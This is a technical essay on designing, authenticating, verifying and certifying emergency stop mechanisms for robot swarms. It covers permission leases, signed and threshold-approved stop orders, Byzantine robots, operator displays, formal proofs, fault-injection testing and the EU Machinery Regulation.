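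Small robots in liquid also need almost no distance to brake. At this scale, the liquid's resistance matters far more than the robot's momentum, so Becker uses a simple model of movement in each direction:

c × velocity = input

Here c is a constant for each robot. When the input falls to zero, so does the velocity, but a current can still carry the robot. If a magnetic field is holding a medical robot in place against the flow of blood, switching off the field could let the blood carry the robot away.

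Since every robot receives the same input, the operator can halt all of them more easily than just one. Becker shows how to guide robots to separate places using small differences in how they turn or by pushing them against obstacles, but the time this takes grows with the square of the number of robots.

Some outside fields steer robots without supplying their energy. In one of Becker's examples, researchers fed iron particles to single-celled organisms and steered them with magnets. These cells swim by beating tiny hairs, so without the field they would keep swimming but lose their steering. Becker also includes Kilobots and other battery-powered robots that all respond to one broadcast. Turning off the broadcast halts them only if they are programmed to stop when the signal is lost.

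### Machines that depend on outside instructions

In the 1990s, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle proposed making machines that build copies of themselves depend on outside instructions that can be withdrawn. In his broadcast architecture, an outside computer holds the plan and sends it step by step to a large number of tiny machines, for example as pressure waves in the surrounding liquid. Each machine can carry out the current instruction but, unlike a bacterium, does not store a complete plan of itself, so the copying stops if the broadcast ends.

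Stopping promptly matters more when machines can copy themselves. If every machine built one copy each hour, a single machine would become 1,024 after ten hours. A 10-hour lease would therefore allow a thousandfold increase after the last renewal, while a 5-second lease would allow almost no growth.

The same approach could control self-repair. Modules could work from their own programs but receive the steps for replacing a failed neighbour from the operator's console, so a stop would also cut off any repair in progress. However, the robots could not repair themselves while out of contact with the console. The method would fail if the modules had enough memory to record the steps and repeat them later. Withdrawing instructions might not stop other movement, so a module with a charged battery could keep driving.

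### Batteries, sunlight and spare parts

Robots with onboard batteries keep running after their external power is cut. The Melbourne drones could hover for up to 26 minutes, and a wheeled robot can run for hours. Shutting off the charging stations would eventually stop such a collective, but far too late for an emergency.

A robot that collects its own energy may keep working every day until something breaks. Suppose it needs 5 watts while working and has a solar panel that supplies 10 watts for six hours a day. The panel collects 60 watt-hours a day, enough for 12 hours of work. To keep energy withdrawal as a backup, the designer would have to leave out the panel or connect it to the motors through a switch that opens when the lease ends.

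Scavenged parts can extend a robot's life in a similar way. The machines in *Robot metabolism* replaced worn parts with fresh ones, each with its own battery, although a person controlled the machines. Suppose a stop order halts 95 of 100 robots with 30 minutes of charge left in each. If the five that missed the order could take the batteries of the other 95, each would gain 19 batteries, enough to run for another nine and a half hours. A halted robot should therefore lock its battery and connectors as well as its wheels, and any store of spare parts should lock when the operator withdraws permission.

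## Who may order a stop and a restart

If robots obey every stop order, a stranger can ground the whole collective, but if they check orders too strictly, they may reject their own operator's order in an emergency. Reducing one of these errors usually increases the other. The Army's kill switch uses one-byte messages with no authentication, so it never rejects its operator's orders, but it also accepts orders from anyone else.

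PX4, an open-source autopilot program for drones, exchanges messages in a format called MAVLink and lets users choose whether to require a valid signature on each one. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, this check is off by default, so the drone accepts every message. Once the operator has installed a secret key and turned the check on, only a signed message can change the key. An operator who loses the key needs physical access to the drone to recover it. This requirement is deliberate, because an attacker could also use any remote method of recovery.

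That rule is reasonable for one drone on a workbench, but with 100 drones in the air, an operator who lost the key could no longer send a stop order that they would accept. If the drones also needed a signed permission signal to keep operating, losing the key would at least halt them, since nobody could renew the permission. Robots on the ground can also carry a stop button that anyone nearby may press without a key. A stranger who misuses it halts only that robot.

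### Why a shared secret fails

The simplest form of authentication gives the operator and all the robots the same secret key. The operator's console calculates a short code from the message and the key, and each robot repeats the calculation to check the code. *TESLA Introduction* (Perrig, 2005) explains that this is insecure for broadcasts because any receiver that can check a code can also produce one. Whoever captures one robot and extracts its key could therefore command all the others. If each of 100 robots has an independent 1% chance of being captured during a mission, the chance that at least one is captured is 63%.

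Giving each robot its own key limits the damage from a compromised key to that robot, but the stop order then needs a separate code for each robot. MAVLink's codes are six bytes long, so 100 of them would take 600 bytes. This is manageable, though radio errors are more likely in longer messages.

With digital signatures, the operator signs each order with a private key, and the robots check it with a public key that cannot create signatures. A captured robot therefore reveals nothing that would let its captor give orders to the rest. The captor could still reprogram that robot to ignore the operator, and signing the orders would not prevent this.

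A signature proves who wrote a message but not when, so a genuine reset order from yesterday still has a valid signature today. Robots therefore also need protection against replay, the reuse of an old message. The signed part of each message should include a number or a time. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* tells receivers to reject a message whose time is more than one minute behind their own clocks. A robot whose clock is two minutes fast would therefore reject a genuine stop order.

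The order numbers described earlier avoid this dependence on clocks. If a robot has lost its record of the highest number it accepted, it should probably accept any correctly signed stop order and refuse every reset until someone has checked the robot. An old stop order may halt it needlessly, but an old reset could start it while people are nearby.

### Requiring several approvals

One operator with the only key is a single point of failure, because the operator may be asleep, out of range or dishonest, and someone may steal the key. *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (Wright, Abadi and Puthoor, 2026) gives the example of search-and-rescue drones spread over so large an area that they need several control stations. A few controllers would sign each instruction together with a threshold signature, in which each controller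 holds a share of the signing key and a chosen number of them must take part to produce a valid signature.

Suppose there are three operators, each reachable 95% of the time, independently of the others, and each operator's key has a 1% chance of having been stolen.

| Approvals needed | Chance that the rightful operators can stop the robots | Chance that thieves hold enough keys to do so |
|---|---|---|
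| Any one of three | 99.99% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 99.3% | 0.03% |
| All three | 85.7% | 0.0001% |

Requiring all three approvals makes theft almost harmless, but about one genuine stop in seven fails. If two approvals are required, a genuine stop fails about once in 138 attempts, and if only one is required, about once in 8,000. The failure rate is higher than that last figure if the operators share a building or a radio mast. With a 1% chance of an outage that cuts off all three, even the one-approval rule fails about once in 100 attempts.

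Extra approvals also take time. If the three operators respond after 2, 5 and 20 seconds, a drone flying at 8 metres per second covers 16 metres before the first approval, 40 before the second and 160 before the third. Computing the signatures adds very little to this delay. Wright and colleagues timed a threshold version of ML-DSA, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers, on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer. A signer's calculations took about 6 milliseconds when two of three had to sign and about 10 milliseconds when all three did, during which the drone would move 8 centimetres.

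Larger groups of signers can be much slower. When five of six had to sign, the calculations took 560 milliseconds. Wright and colleagues propose alternatives that would stay secure however much computing power an attacker had. In the faster version, signing for 20 receivers took about 45 milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi, and checking took up to 145 milliseconds. But the size of the signature grows with the square of the number of receivers. At the security setting they tested, a signature for 100 robots would contain a million tags, or 4 megabytes at four bytes per tag, which seems far too large for an emergency broadcast.

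### One person to stop, two to restart

Stops and restarts can require different numbers of approvals. Any one operator could stop the robots, while a restart would need two. With the figures above, a genuine stop order would succeed 99.99% of the time, and a thief would need two keys to restart the robots. A restart would fail slightly more often, but a delayed restart is usually less dangerous than a delayed stop.

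Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, simulated a similar rule with two drones and a ground vehicle. Each vehicle has a safety board that checks readings such as tilt, battery charge and distance to obstacles, and blocks the vehicle's commands if any one reading is bad. A mission can start only if several sensors agree and a human supervisor authorises it. No mission started in any of the 20 runs in which the supervisor refused, though by the team's statistics this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 16%.

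Authorisation in this system lasts 15 seconds and does not renew expired sensor evidence. When the supervisor took 20 seconds to decide, the evidence behind the request had expired and no mission started. Approval for a restart should probably expire too. If the second operator approves ten minutes after the first, people may have walked in among the robots since the first operator looked.

Tests by Borghoff and colleagues also support keeping the stop circuit separate from the control program. In one test, a tampered control program ignored the safety board, and the drone hit a building in all ten runs. When the team put a separate gate between that program and the autopilot, no drone hit a building.

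This rule is vulnerable to sabotage, because making it easy for operators to stop the robots also makes it easy for anyone who wants them idle. In ten runs with a clock fault, the safety board blocked every command to a healthy vehicle. A dishonest operator could do much the same with one valid key. If inspecting the robots and collecting two approvals takes ten minutes, six false stops an hour would keep the collective halted all day.

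Giving each operator a separate key seems a better defence against misuse than limiting the number of stops, since a limit could block a genuine one. The record would then show who ordered each stop, and the other two operators could jointly withdraw a key that someone is misusing. The rule also depends on a halted robot doing little harm. For drones over water, or robots bringing medicine to trapped people, a false stop can be as serious as a missed one, so requiring two approvals for a stop may be worth the delay.

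### Robots that send false messages

Some orders and reports come from other members of the collective. A Byzantine robot is a member that sends false or inconsistent messages, either because it is faulty or someone has taken control of it. Swarms have several ways to reach agreement despite such robots, and most give little weight to a message that no other robot supports.

*Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes one of these methods, W-MSR, for robots that repeatedly average a value such as their speed. The designer chooses F, the number of bad neighbours each robot should tolerate. Before averaging, a robot discards up to F of the highest values above its own and up to F of the lowest values below it. Suppose F is 1, a robot's own value is 5, and its neighbours report 4.8, 5.1, 5.2 and 50. The robot discards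 4.8 and 50, then averages the other two values with its own to get 5.1. Without the filter, the average would be about 14.

Suppose an operator tries to halt the swarm through one robot, which reports a speed of zero. A neighbouring robot is flying at 8 metres per second, and its five other neighbours also report 8. It discards the zero as an outlier and keeps flying at 8. If two of its six neighbours report zero, it can discard only one of them, and its next average is 6.7.

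*Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values* (2018) gives the general rule that robots using W-MSR can settle on an arbitrary value only if at least F + 1 robots act as leaders and hold that value. The more rogue robots the designer prepares for, the more robots the operator must control directly to stop the rest.

Having enough leaders may not ensure that every robot follows them. When F is 1, all the followers are guaranteed to adopt the leaders' value only if every possible group of followers includes a robot with at least three neighbours outside the group. A chain doesn't meet this condition because no robot in it has more than two neighbours. *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025) presents a method for networks with too few links, in which only some of the followers are certain to follow. That may be good enough for a task,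 but if the leaders order a stop, some robots could keep running.

The filter cannot distinguish an operator from a rogue robot, since both try to pull the group towards a value it does not already hold. *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values in Time-Varying Graphs* (2019) points out that misbehaving robots can count as "leaders" that draw the others towards harmful values. A signature shows that a stop order came from an operator, so robots should act on a signed order directly instead of averaging it with their neighbours' reports.

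### What happens if robots vote on a stop

Voting creates the same conflict. Suppose a swarm of 100 robots needs 67 votes to stop, the threshold the RT-ByzCast protocol would use for a group of that size. The rule prevents 33 rogue robots from halting the swarm on their own. But 34 robots can block the operator by voting against the stop, even if none of them is malicious. If a partition splits the swarm into groups of 60 and 40, neither group can collect 67 votes, and all 100 robots keep moving even if every one has received the operator's order.

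The problem is harder in an open swarm, where robots join and leave during the mission and may belong to different owners. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) tested a swarm that decides for itself which members to expel, in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*. A blockchain is a shared record to which members add entries in linked blocks, so that nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. A smart contract is a program stored in that record that applies rules automatically. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, uses smart contracts to govern itself by its members' votes.

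In this DAO, a vote begins when at least half of the swarm, and no fewer than five robots, propose an expulsion. Each eligible robot then submits a list of suspects. After five more blocks, the contract expels every robot that appears on at least half of the lists and has at least five votes against it. Nobody vets newcomers before they enter. The experiment's rules admit two or three robots for each one expelled and, in some tests, a few more at set times. Newcomers must complete a probation of either one or ten valid measurements before they can vote.

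The simulated swarms started with 12 robots, which had to estimate how much of a floor was white. Byzantine robots reported false values and voted against honest members. In the hardest test, all 12 original robots were honest and every newcomer was Byzantine. The Byzantine share rose as high as 80% with a probation of ten measurements, but fell below a third by the end. With a probation of one measurement, it reached 100% and stayed high. No new Byzantine robots entered during the last 15 minutes, which made the recovery easier. Even with the longer probation, the swarm expelled some honest robots.

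Zakir and colleagues repeated this test with real robots, starting with eight and allowing up to 24. The number of robots changed in much the same way as in simulation, but the team ran each of four settings only once.

None of these tests included a stop order. If the swarm voted on a stop in the same way, the five blocks alone would take at least 75 seconds at the intended 15 seconds per block. A drone flying at 8 metres per second covers 600 metres in that time. The vote might also never finish, because only the original robots could add blocks, and the blockchain could stall once newcomers had voted out enough of them. An operator who relied on the blockchain to stop the swarm would then have no way to stop it.

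An expelled robot's motors may still run. The contract tells the other robots to ignore it, and its part of the blockchain shuts down, so a stop order sent through the blockchain would presumably no longer reach it. Expelled robots therefore need to keep obeying the operator's signed orders until someone has collected them.

Zakir and colleagues discuss what authority people could have over the robots, though they did not test it. People would set the rules for voting, the conditions for an emergency pause and the kinds of action that need a human signature. Robots would vote on routine matters within those rules. People could intervene only in ways they had agreed on beforehand. A delay between passing a rule change and applying it would give a supervisor time to reject a malicious change.

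This division is sensible for membership and slow decisions, but an emergency pause should not wait for the next block. The stop order should go straight to each robot's receiver, and the blockchain can record it afterwards. The robots should also be unable to vote away the rule that makes them obey a stop order. Shared approval suits a restart much better, since waiting an extra 75 seconds does little harm while the robots are halted.

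### What the operator can see

An operator with full authority still has to notice that something is wrong. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones flying across a map. The number of drones varied between clips, from 4 to 24. One drone vanished partway through, and the viewers had to name its colour and rate their mental workload.

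People tended to report a higher workload after a small decrease in the number of drones than when the number had stayed the same, as if some of the earlier effort lingered. After a small increase, their workload was the same or lower. Changes of eight or more drones instead affected accuracy, which fell after increases and rose after decreases. A self-repairing collective that suddenly sent out many replacements could therefore make its operator less likely to spot a problem at a critical time.

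Hunt and colleagues suggest that large changes shock people into a mental reset, but the evidence is mixed. Some participants described panic or surprise. However, the team had predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from its usual level, and the measured differences became smaller instead. The task also involved only monitoring, so nobody had to decide whether to stop anything, and the study was not meant to imitate a real drone failure.

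It can also be hard to choose which robots to stop. Suppose an operator watching 100 drones needs ten seconds to identify the faulty one and gets it right 80% of the time. The faulty drone travels 80 metres in that time, and one time in five the operator halts a healthy drone while the faulty one flies on. Halting all 100 avoids both problems but may bring down 99 healthy drones. An order to halt every robot within, say, 50 metres of a point on the map would be a useful compromise, because the operator can often see where the danger is before working out which robot is causing it.

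### Whether the operator can question the display

Earlier design choices shape what the operator sees. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of research on drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) argues that the display filters, combines and scores information before the operator makes any decision. One reviewed study used drones to measure casualties' heart rates and failed to get a reading in a third of its recordings, and a single confidence score can hide such gaps.

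A display that reads "98% halted" would have the same fault. The operator needs to know where the remaining robots are, whether they are moving or just not reporting, and how old each report is. The operator must also be able to act against the display, for example by ordering a stop when every indicator is green but someone on the ground is shouting. The software may show a warning, but it should not make the operator justify the order first.

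Longo uses the term "meaningful human control" for oversight in which the system responds to relevant facts and human reasons, and at least one responsible person or institution understands what it can do and answers for its effects. A supervisor watching a screen does not meet this standard without enough information to judge the situation and enough power to change it. Operators whose stop orders go to a vote lack the power, even if they have the information, while those who hold a valid key but see only an average lack the information.

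Software that adjusts to the operator's state could take away some of the operator's power to stop the robots. Longo describes systems that estimate fatigue or overload from signals such as heart rate and brain activity, then shift tasks from the operator to the swarm. The operator often cannot see why tasks have shifted, and the estimate may be wrong, particularly for people whose responses differ from those in the training data. Such a system could reasonably take over route planning, but its estimate of fatigue should not change the operator's power to stop the robots.

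Longo also warns that the person closest to the machine tends to take the blame for failures that began elsewhere. If a log records only that an operator pressed stop 12 seconds too late, investigators may overlook that the display took 10 seconds to show the fault or that a second approver did not answer. The log should therefore record what the operator could see at each moment, when each approval arrived and which robots rejected the order.

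## How stop mechanisms are tested, proved and certified

An operator entitled to stop a collective still needs good reason to believe that the stop will work. Engineers may call a stop mechanism "verified" because it worked in trials, because they proved a property of a mathematical model of it, or because an assessor certified that it meets a standard.

Trials use real motors, radios and weather, but they cover only the situations the team tried. For example, the Army's kill switch worked in field tests, but no drone was in the air during them. A proof covers every situation the model allows, including ones nobody thought of, but the real robots may not match the model. A certificate covers only what the standard requires, so one issued under a standard for single machines is not evidence about a whole collective.

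A proof that relies on a time limit does not apply to a program that exceeds it, even if the mathematics is sound. Every half-second, each of the eight drones in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* calculated a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds, and it braked if its box overlapped another drone's. The team allowed 5 milliseconds for the calculation, but it took up to 16 on the drones' small computers because the program started another, longer round whenever any time was left. A revised program predicted the length of the next round before starting it, which cut the worst case to 5.3 milliseconds.

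Such tests are rare. The same team surveyed 330 research papers on swarms and found that only 8% included an outdoor experiment, and only 1% included one with more than three drones flying.

Because each kind of evidence has different weaknesses, some researchers combine several kinds. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, studied five wheeled robots that fetch items in a public cloakroom. They built a mathematical model, ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator and ten in a detailed one, then used real robots. They put data from the simulators into the model so that its probabilities had some basis in how the robots behaved.

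### The property to prove

A proof needs an exact statement of what the stop must do. In words, after a valid stop order every robot is halted within time T, and it remains halted until an authorised reset. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, this becomes

for every robot i: G ( stop → F≤T ( haltedᵢ W reset ) )

G means "at every moment", and the arrow means "if … then". F≤T means "at some moment within the next T seconds". W means "until", but it doesn't require the reset to ever happen. With the ordinary "until", the formula would be false whenever nobody restarted the robots.

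In the formula, "stop" should mean that the operator has sent the order. If it meant that the robot had received the order, a robot with a dead receiver would satisfy the formula while driving around. "Halted" should mean that the robot is physically at rest in its safe state, since a program can record a halt while the wheels still turn. "Every robot" should include robots that the others have expelled. Robots that join after the deadline need a separate rule, such as starting up halted.

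A stop can also conflict with other properties that engineers want to prove. Abeywickrama and colleagues require that fewer than 10% of the cloakroom robots stand still outside the delivery area for more than 10 seconds. In a group of five, one halted robot is 20%, so a successful stop would violate the requirement. The designer would have to suspend the requirement during a stop.

Another rule keeps robots out of a zone in front of the fire exit and allows no more than one at a time in a buffer around it. This rule should still apply during a stop, but a robot that halts in the buffer could stay there for hours.

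### Checking every state

In model checking, a program checks every state that a model can reach for one that breaks the required property. If it finds one, it produces a counterexample, the sequence of steps that led there. However, the number of states to check grows exponentially with the number of robots.

*Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to the alpha algorithm, a set of rules for keeping a swarm together. A robot normally drives straight ahead. If it loses contact with one and has too few neighbours left, it turns round. When it regains contact, it turns in a random direction.

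In one version of the model, the robots move on an 8 × 8 grid. Each robot has 64 possible positions, four directions and two states of motion, or 64 × 4 × 2 = 512 combinations. Three robots together have 512³, or about 134 million. Tracking whose turn it is to move raises the total to between 400 million and 2.8 billion, depending on how strictly the robots take turns. For 100 robots, the positions and motions alone would give 512^100 combinations, a number with 271 digits.

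Antuña and colleagues reduced the number of states by describing positions relative to one of the robots, so that a swarm heading north and the same swarm heading south count as one case. For three robots, the largest grid they could check grew from 8 × 8 to 16 × 16. On a 6 × 6 grid, the checking time fell from almost ten hours to seven minutes. But checking four robots on that grid still took longer than the five-day limit unless the team restricted where the robots started.

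They checked whether all the robots are eventually connected, a property that a relayed stop order also depends on. In their own version of the model, it held for three robots on grids up to 4 × 4 and failed on a 5 × 5 grid. In a counterexample from the earlier version, all three robots drive south forever and one never regains contact, so a stop order passed between neighbours would never reach it.

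The counterexample may be very unlikely, because the search also covers runs in which every random choice turns out badly. Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely such runs are, but it is even harder to scale up. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (Schupp, Leofante and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier researchers found the method feasible for fewer than four robots.

Abeywickrama and colleagues shrank the model another way, by counting how many robots are in each state instead of tracking them individually. If each of 100 robots can be working, repairing, halted or ready, there are 4^100 combinations, or about 10^60, but only 176,851 sets of counts. However, the counts do not record where each robot is or which neighbours it can hear. The count is "99 halted, 1 working" whether the last robot is beside the transmitter or behind a steel hull that could block the stop signal.

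Most of these models also leave out the physics of movement. Schupp and colleagues propose hybrid automata, which combine a program's separate states with quantities that change continuously, such as speed. Checking a stop deadline requires something like this, because a drone still takes time to brake after accepting the order. No program can settle every question about which states a hybrid automaton can reach, so the tools deliberately overestimate the set of reachable states. If no state in this larger set has a robot moving after the deadline, the stop works in the model. If one does, the danger may be real or may come from the overestimate.

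### Results for any number of robots

A collective that loses and recruits members has no fixed size, so a proof for 100 robots may not apply an hour later. Parameterised verification is used to seek proofs that hold for any number of robots. One approach is to find a cutoff, a group size for which, if a property holds, it also holds for every larger group.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, found very small cutoffs for a simple model of halting robots. Each robot moves forward along its own track and has a position sensor that can be wrong by one place. It halts when the sensor reads 3 or more, so it always stops at position 2, 3 or 4. One property they checked was that whenever a robot has halted, it can be sure that every other robot is within this target area. Checking two robots took less than a tenth of a second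 and proved the property for any number of robots. A direct check of 90 robots had not finished building the model after an hour.

They also found that a halted robot cannot be sure the others have halted, because the robots' sensors may give different readings. An operator who sees one robot at rest cannot be sure of this either.

The cutoff is small because these robots do not exchange messages, and each halts on its own sensor reading. Stop orders that robots relay to each other are harder to verify. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) explains that cutoffs for systems that communicate by broadcast can be too large to use. In one of its examples, a process can reach a certain state only if the system has at least 16 processes. If that state represented a robot ignoring a stop order, tests with 15 robots would never reveal it.

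It also matters whether a proof shows that all the robots can halt or that they all must. *Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols is Easy* (2020) studies whether, above some number of agents, there is always a way for all of them to end in a chosen final state. A swarm could pass this test and still have many possible runs in which some robots never halt.

### Rings, gathering and patterns

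Other proofs concern robots that coordinate only by looking at one another. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues, 2017) studies a fixed number of robots on a ring with any number of positions. Each robot repeatedly looks at the others' positions, calculates a move and makes it. One standard task is gathering, in which all the robots must meet at one position and then stop.

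Sangnier and colleagues proved that no program can decide, for every possible set of rules, whether the robots will reach a goal such as gathering. A program can decide whether they will avoid a forbidden arrangement if each robot looks and moves in a single step. If robots may act on an outdated view, no program can decide this in general either, though it remains possible for a restricted class of rules.

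A stop with a deadline is an avoidance question, since the forbidden situation is a robot still moving after time T. But these robots could not use a latched stop, because they have no memory and would lose the order after one move.

A person can sometimes prove properties that no automatic method can. *Computer Aided Formal Design of Swarm Robotics Algorithms* uses Pactole, a library for Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof a person writes. Pactole supports proofs for an unspecified number of robots, some of which may be Byzantine. Sangnier and colleagues cite Pactole proofs that robots can gather under certain conditions.

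The paper proves that a chain of robots between a base and a moving rescue team never breaks and that no two robots collide. The proof assumes that the robots act in step, none is faulty, and the base has enough robots to send out. An unbroken chain would be a good route for a stop order. But once the robots halted, the rescue team could walk out of range, and the proof would no longer apply.

Coppola, Guo and colleagues (2018) avoided the growth in states by analysing what a single robot can sense (*Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm*). A robot that can detect whether a neighbour occupies each of the eight places around it has 2⁸ − 1 = 255 possible views, because the swarm never leaves it without a neighbour. This number is the same for ten robots or 10,000. Each robot stays put if its view could belong to the finished pattern and otherwise moves around its neighbours.

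The proof shows that the robots never collide or separate, and that some sequence of moves always leads to the pattern. It assumes that they start connected, share a compass direction and can tell when a neighbour is moving. It gives no upper limit on how long forming the pattern takes, and the robots' rest is only temporary. If one robot disappeared, its neighbours would see the change and might start moving again, which helps repair but would undo a stop.

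### The missing proof of a whole-swarm stop

There appears to be no published proof that an entire swarm halts by a deadline while messages are lost, robots fail and the remaining robots make repairs. The closest results cover only parts of this problem. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists verified control programs for surgical robots and for a ground vehicle's navigation, but these concern single robots. In the corrected heartbeat protocols that Atif and Mousavi checked, when one process ends, the others end too, but the processes are computer programs without brakes or momentum.

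The closest practical example is the eight drones that braked to avoid collisions. During their mission, the ground station ordered all of them to fly to the same point, as a faulty controller might. The drones detected that they were on a collision course, braked and held their positions until the ground station sent an all-clear, even though many of the messages between them were lost. But this mechanism would not have stopped a drone that was flying away from the others.

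A permission signal would make a full proof much easier. If every robot receives its permission directly from the operator's transmitter, no robot's halt depends on another's. Engineers could then prove that one robot halts by the deadline, and the result would hold for any number of robots of the same kind, much as it did for the robots on separate tracks. Lost messages could only make a robot halt sooner.

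The proof would have to assume that no robot can renew another's permission, reset its latch or move it. Self-repair could violate the last assumption because a working module may carry or drag a halted one. The proof would also have to assume that each robot's timer and brakes work, which only tests and reliability calculations can support.

### What a run of clean trials shows

A stop that has never failed in testing may still fail. If it fails in a fraction p of attempts, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually reject values of p that would make this chance less than 5%. The largest value that remains is

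p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a stop mechanism works in all 30 trials, its failure rate could still be about 10%. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a failure. If stopping, checking and restarting the collective takes ten minutes, those trials take 500 hours.

Counting each robot's stop as a separate trial does not reduce the number of tests needed. Thirty clean stops of a 100-robot collective include 3,000 clean stops by individual robots, which supports a failure rate below 0.1% per robot if the robots fail independently. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one of the 100 keeps moving is 9.5%, the same upper limit that the 30 collective stops give directly.

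A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. A team with one failure in 3,000 trials would need about 1,700 more trials without a failure to support a failure rate below 0.1%. If the team changes the design to fix the fault, the earlier trials no longer count in full, because the new version may have faults of its own.

The rule also requires independent trials. The drone team forced 140 potential collisions and the drones avoided all of them, which would support a failure rate below about 2%. But the flights took place in only six swarm deployments, and flights on the same day share weather, software and radio interference. If each deployment counted as one trial, the exact formula would allow a failure rate of up to 39%. The right upper limit probably lies between the two.

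### A fault-injection test plan

Ordinary trials may never include the faults that matter most, so engineers introduce them deliberately, a method called fault injection. Zhu and colleagues cut all communication in their simulated groups for 0.5, 1 or 30 seconds, with 50 trials of each, to test whether the group recovered. A stop test would use similar faults but check that the group did not start moving again.

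The following plan is a suggestion for the 100-robot collective, which has a 2-second permission signal and a 4.4-second limit for the whole stop.

| Fault | How to introduce it | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | Block all links between 40 robots and the rest, including the operator, for 1, 3 and 30 seconds | Every robot meets the deadline, and none restarts when the links return |
| Dead receiver | Disconnect one robot's stop receiver but leave its motors and ordinary radio on | The robot halts when its permission expires, and its neighbours do not renew it |
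| Failed brain robot | Cut the brain robot's power just before, during and just after it passes on the order | Its replacement neither resumes the mission nor releases halted robots |
| Joining robot | Switch on a spare within range while the others are halting | The spare stays halted until a reset and a separate start command |

The partition times fall on both sides of the 2-second limit because errors often occur close to a timeout. The team should also repeat each test during a repair, for example by removing a module and starting the test once its neighbours begin to move. It should test combinations of faults too, because a replacement brain robot with a dead stop receiver could be worse than either fault alone.

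The team should use an overhead camera or motion sensors to check whether each robot has halted, since a robot can send its confirmation before its motors stop. They should then keep watching for longer than the longest timeout or repair cycle in the software. A ten-minute test cannot show that the robots stay halted overnight, when batteries run down and programs restart.

The number of trials grows quickly with the number of faults and timings tested. Four faults, each tested before, during and after the stop order, make 12 cases. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1% in each case, engineers need 300 trials per case without a failure, or 3,600 in total. They could run most of these in simulation and repeat a sample on real robots, particularly those in which the robots came closest to missing the stop deadline.

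### Reliability levels for the stop circuit

Safety standards set hardware targets that are too strict to demonstrate by trials alone. ISO 13849-1 covers the parts of a machine's control system that perform safety functions, and grades them from performance level a to e. At level d, dangerous failures occur on average once every one million to ten million hours. IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems, uses the same range for its safety integrity level 2 when a function operates often or continuously.

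By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, it takes three million hours without a dangerous failure to support a claim that such failures occur less than once in a million hours. A hundred robots running day and night would need almost three and a half years. Engineers therefore calculate the level from the components' failure rates, the circuit's structure and how well the circuit detects its own faults.

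A level that is adequate for one machine may be too low for a collective. Suppose each of 100 robots has a stop circuit that fails dangerously once in a million hours, and the fault stays hidden until someone tests the circuit. If operators test every circuit once a year, the chance that at least one robot cannot stop at any random moment is about one in three. With daily tests, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Frequent automatic tests may therefore improve a large collective's ability to stop more than slightly better components would.

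### Standards for single machines and supervised fleets

ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard described earlier, applies to machinery in general. Three other standards cover kinds of equipment that a robot collective might include:

- IEC 62745 covers wireless control systems for machinery, including what should happen when the radio link fails.
- ISO 10218, revised in 2025, has one part for industrial robots and another for the installations that use them.
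- ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, such as those that carry pallets in warehouses, and the systems they belong to.

These standards suit fixed work cells, machines with a known outline, and fleets under a common control system. None appears to set a test for a decentralised collective whose members relay orders, replace one another and join during operation. Every robot in such a collective could hold a valid certificate, and a stop order could still fail to reach one of them.

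Researchers have developed AERoS, a six-stage process for building the safety case for a swarm, and Abeywickrama and colleagues took their cloakroom requirements from it. Engineers using AERoS specify safe behaviour for the swarm as a whole rather than concentrating on each robot. A complete stop would fit naturally into such a specification, but AERoS is a method for gathering evidence, not a standard for certifying products.

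### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law will soon contain specific rules for autonomous mobile machines, under the Machinery Regulation. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, the regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and repeals the current Machinery Directive that day. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the consolidated text as of 29 May 2026.

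The May text is already out of date. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP. The amendment deals with the overlap between the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. EUROGIP's example is an autonomous anti-collision device, which could fall under both. Flying drones generally come under aviation rules instead.

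The rule most relevant to stopping is about supervision. *The new machinery regulation is published*, from the European farm-machinery industry association CEMA, explains that an autonomous mobile machine must send information and alerts to a supervisor, who can stop and restart it. A white paper from HMS Networks, which makes industrial communication equipment, places this requirement in section 3.2.4 of the regulation's Annex III and describes it as safe remote stopping.

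Both accounts describe a supervisor and a machine, and neither explains how the rule would apply to a decentralised collective. If each robot counts as a separate machine, a supervisor might be able to stop any one of the 100 robots but have no command that stops them all at once. If the collective counts as one machine, its boundaries change whenever a robot joins or leaves.

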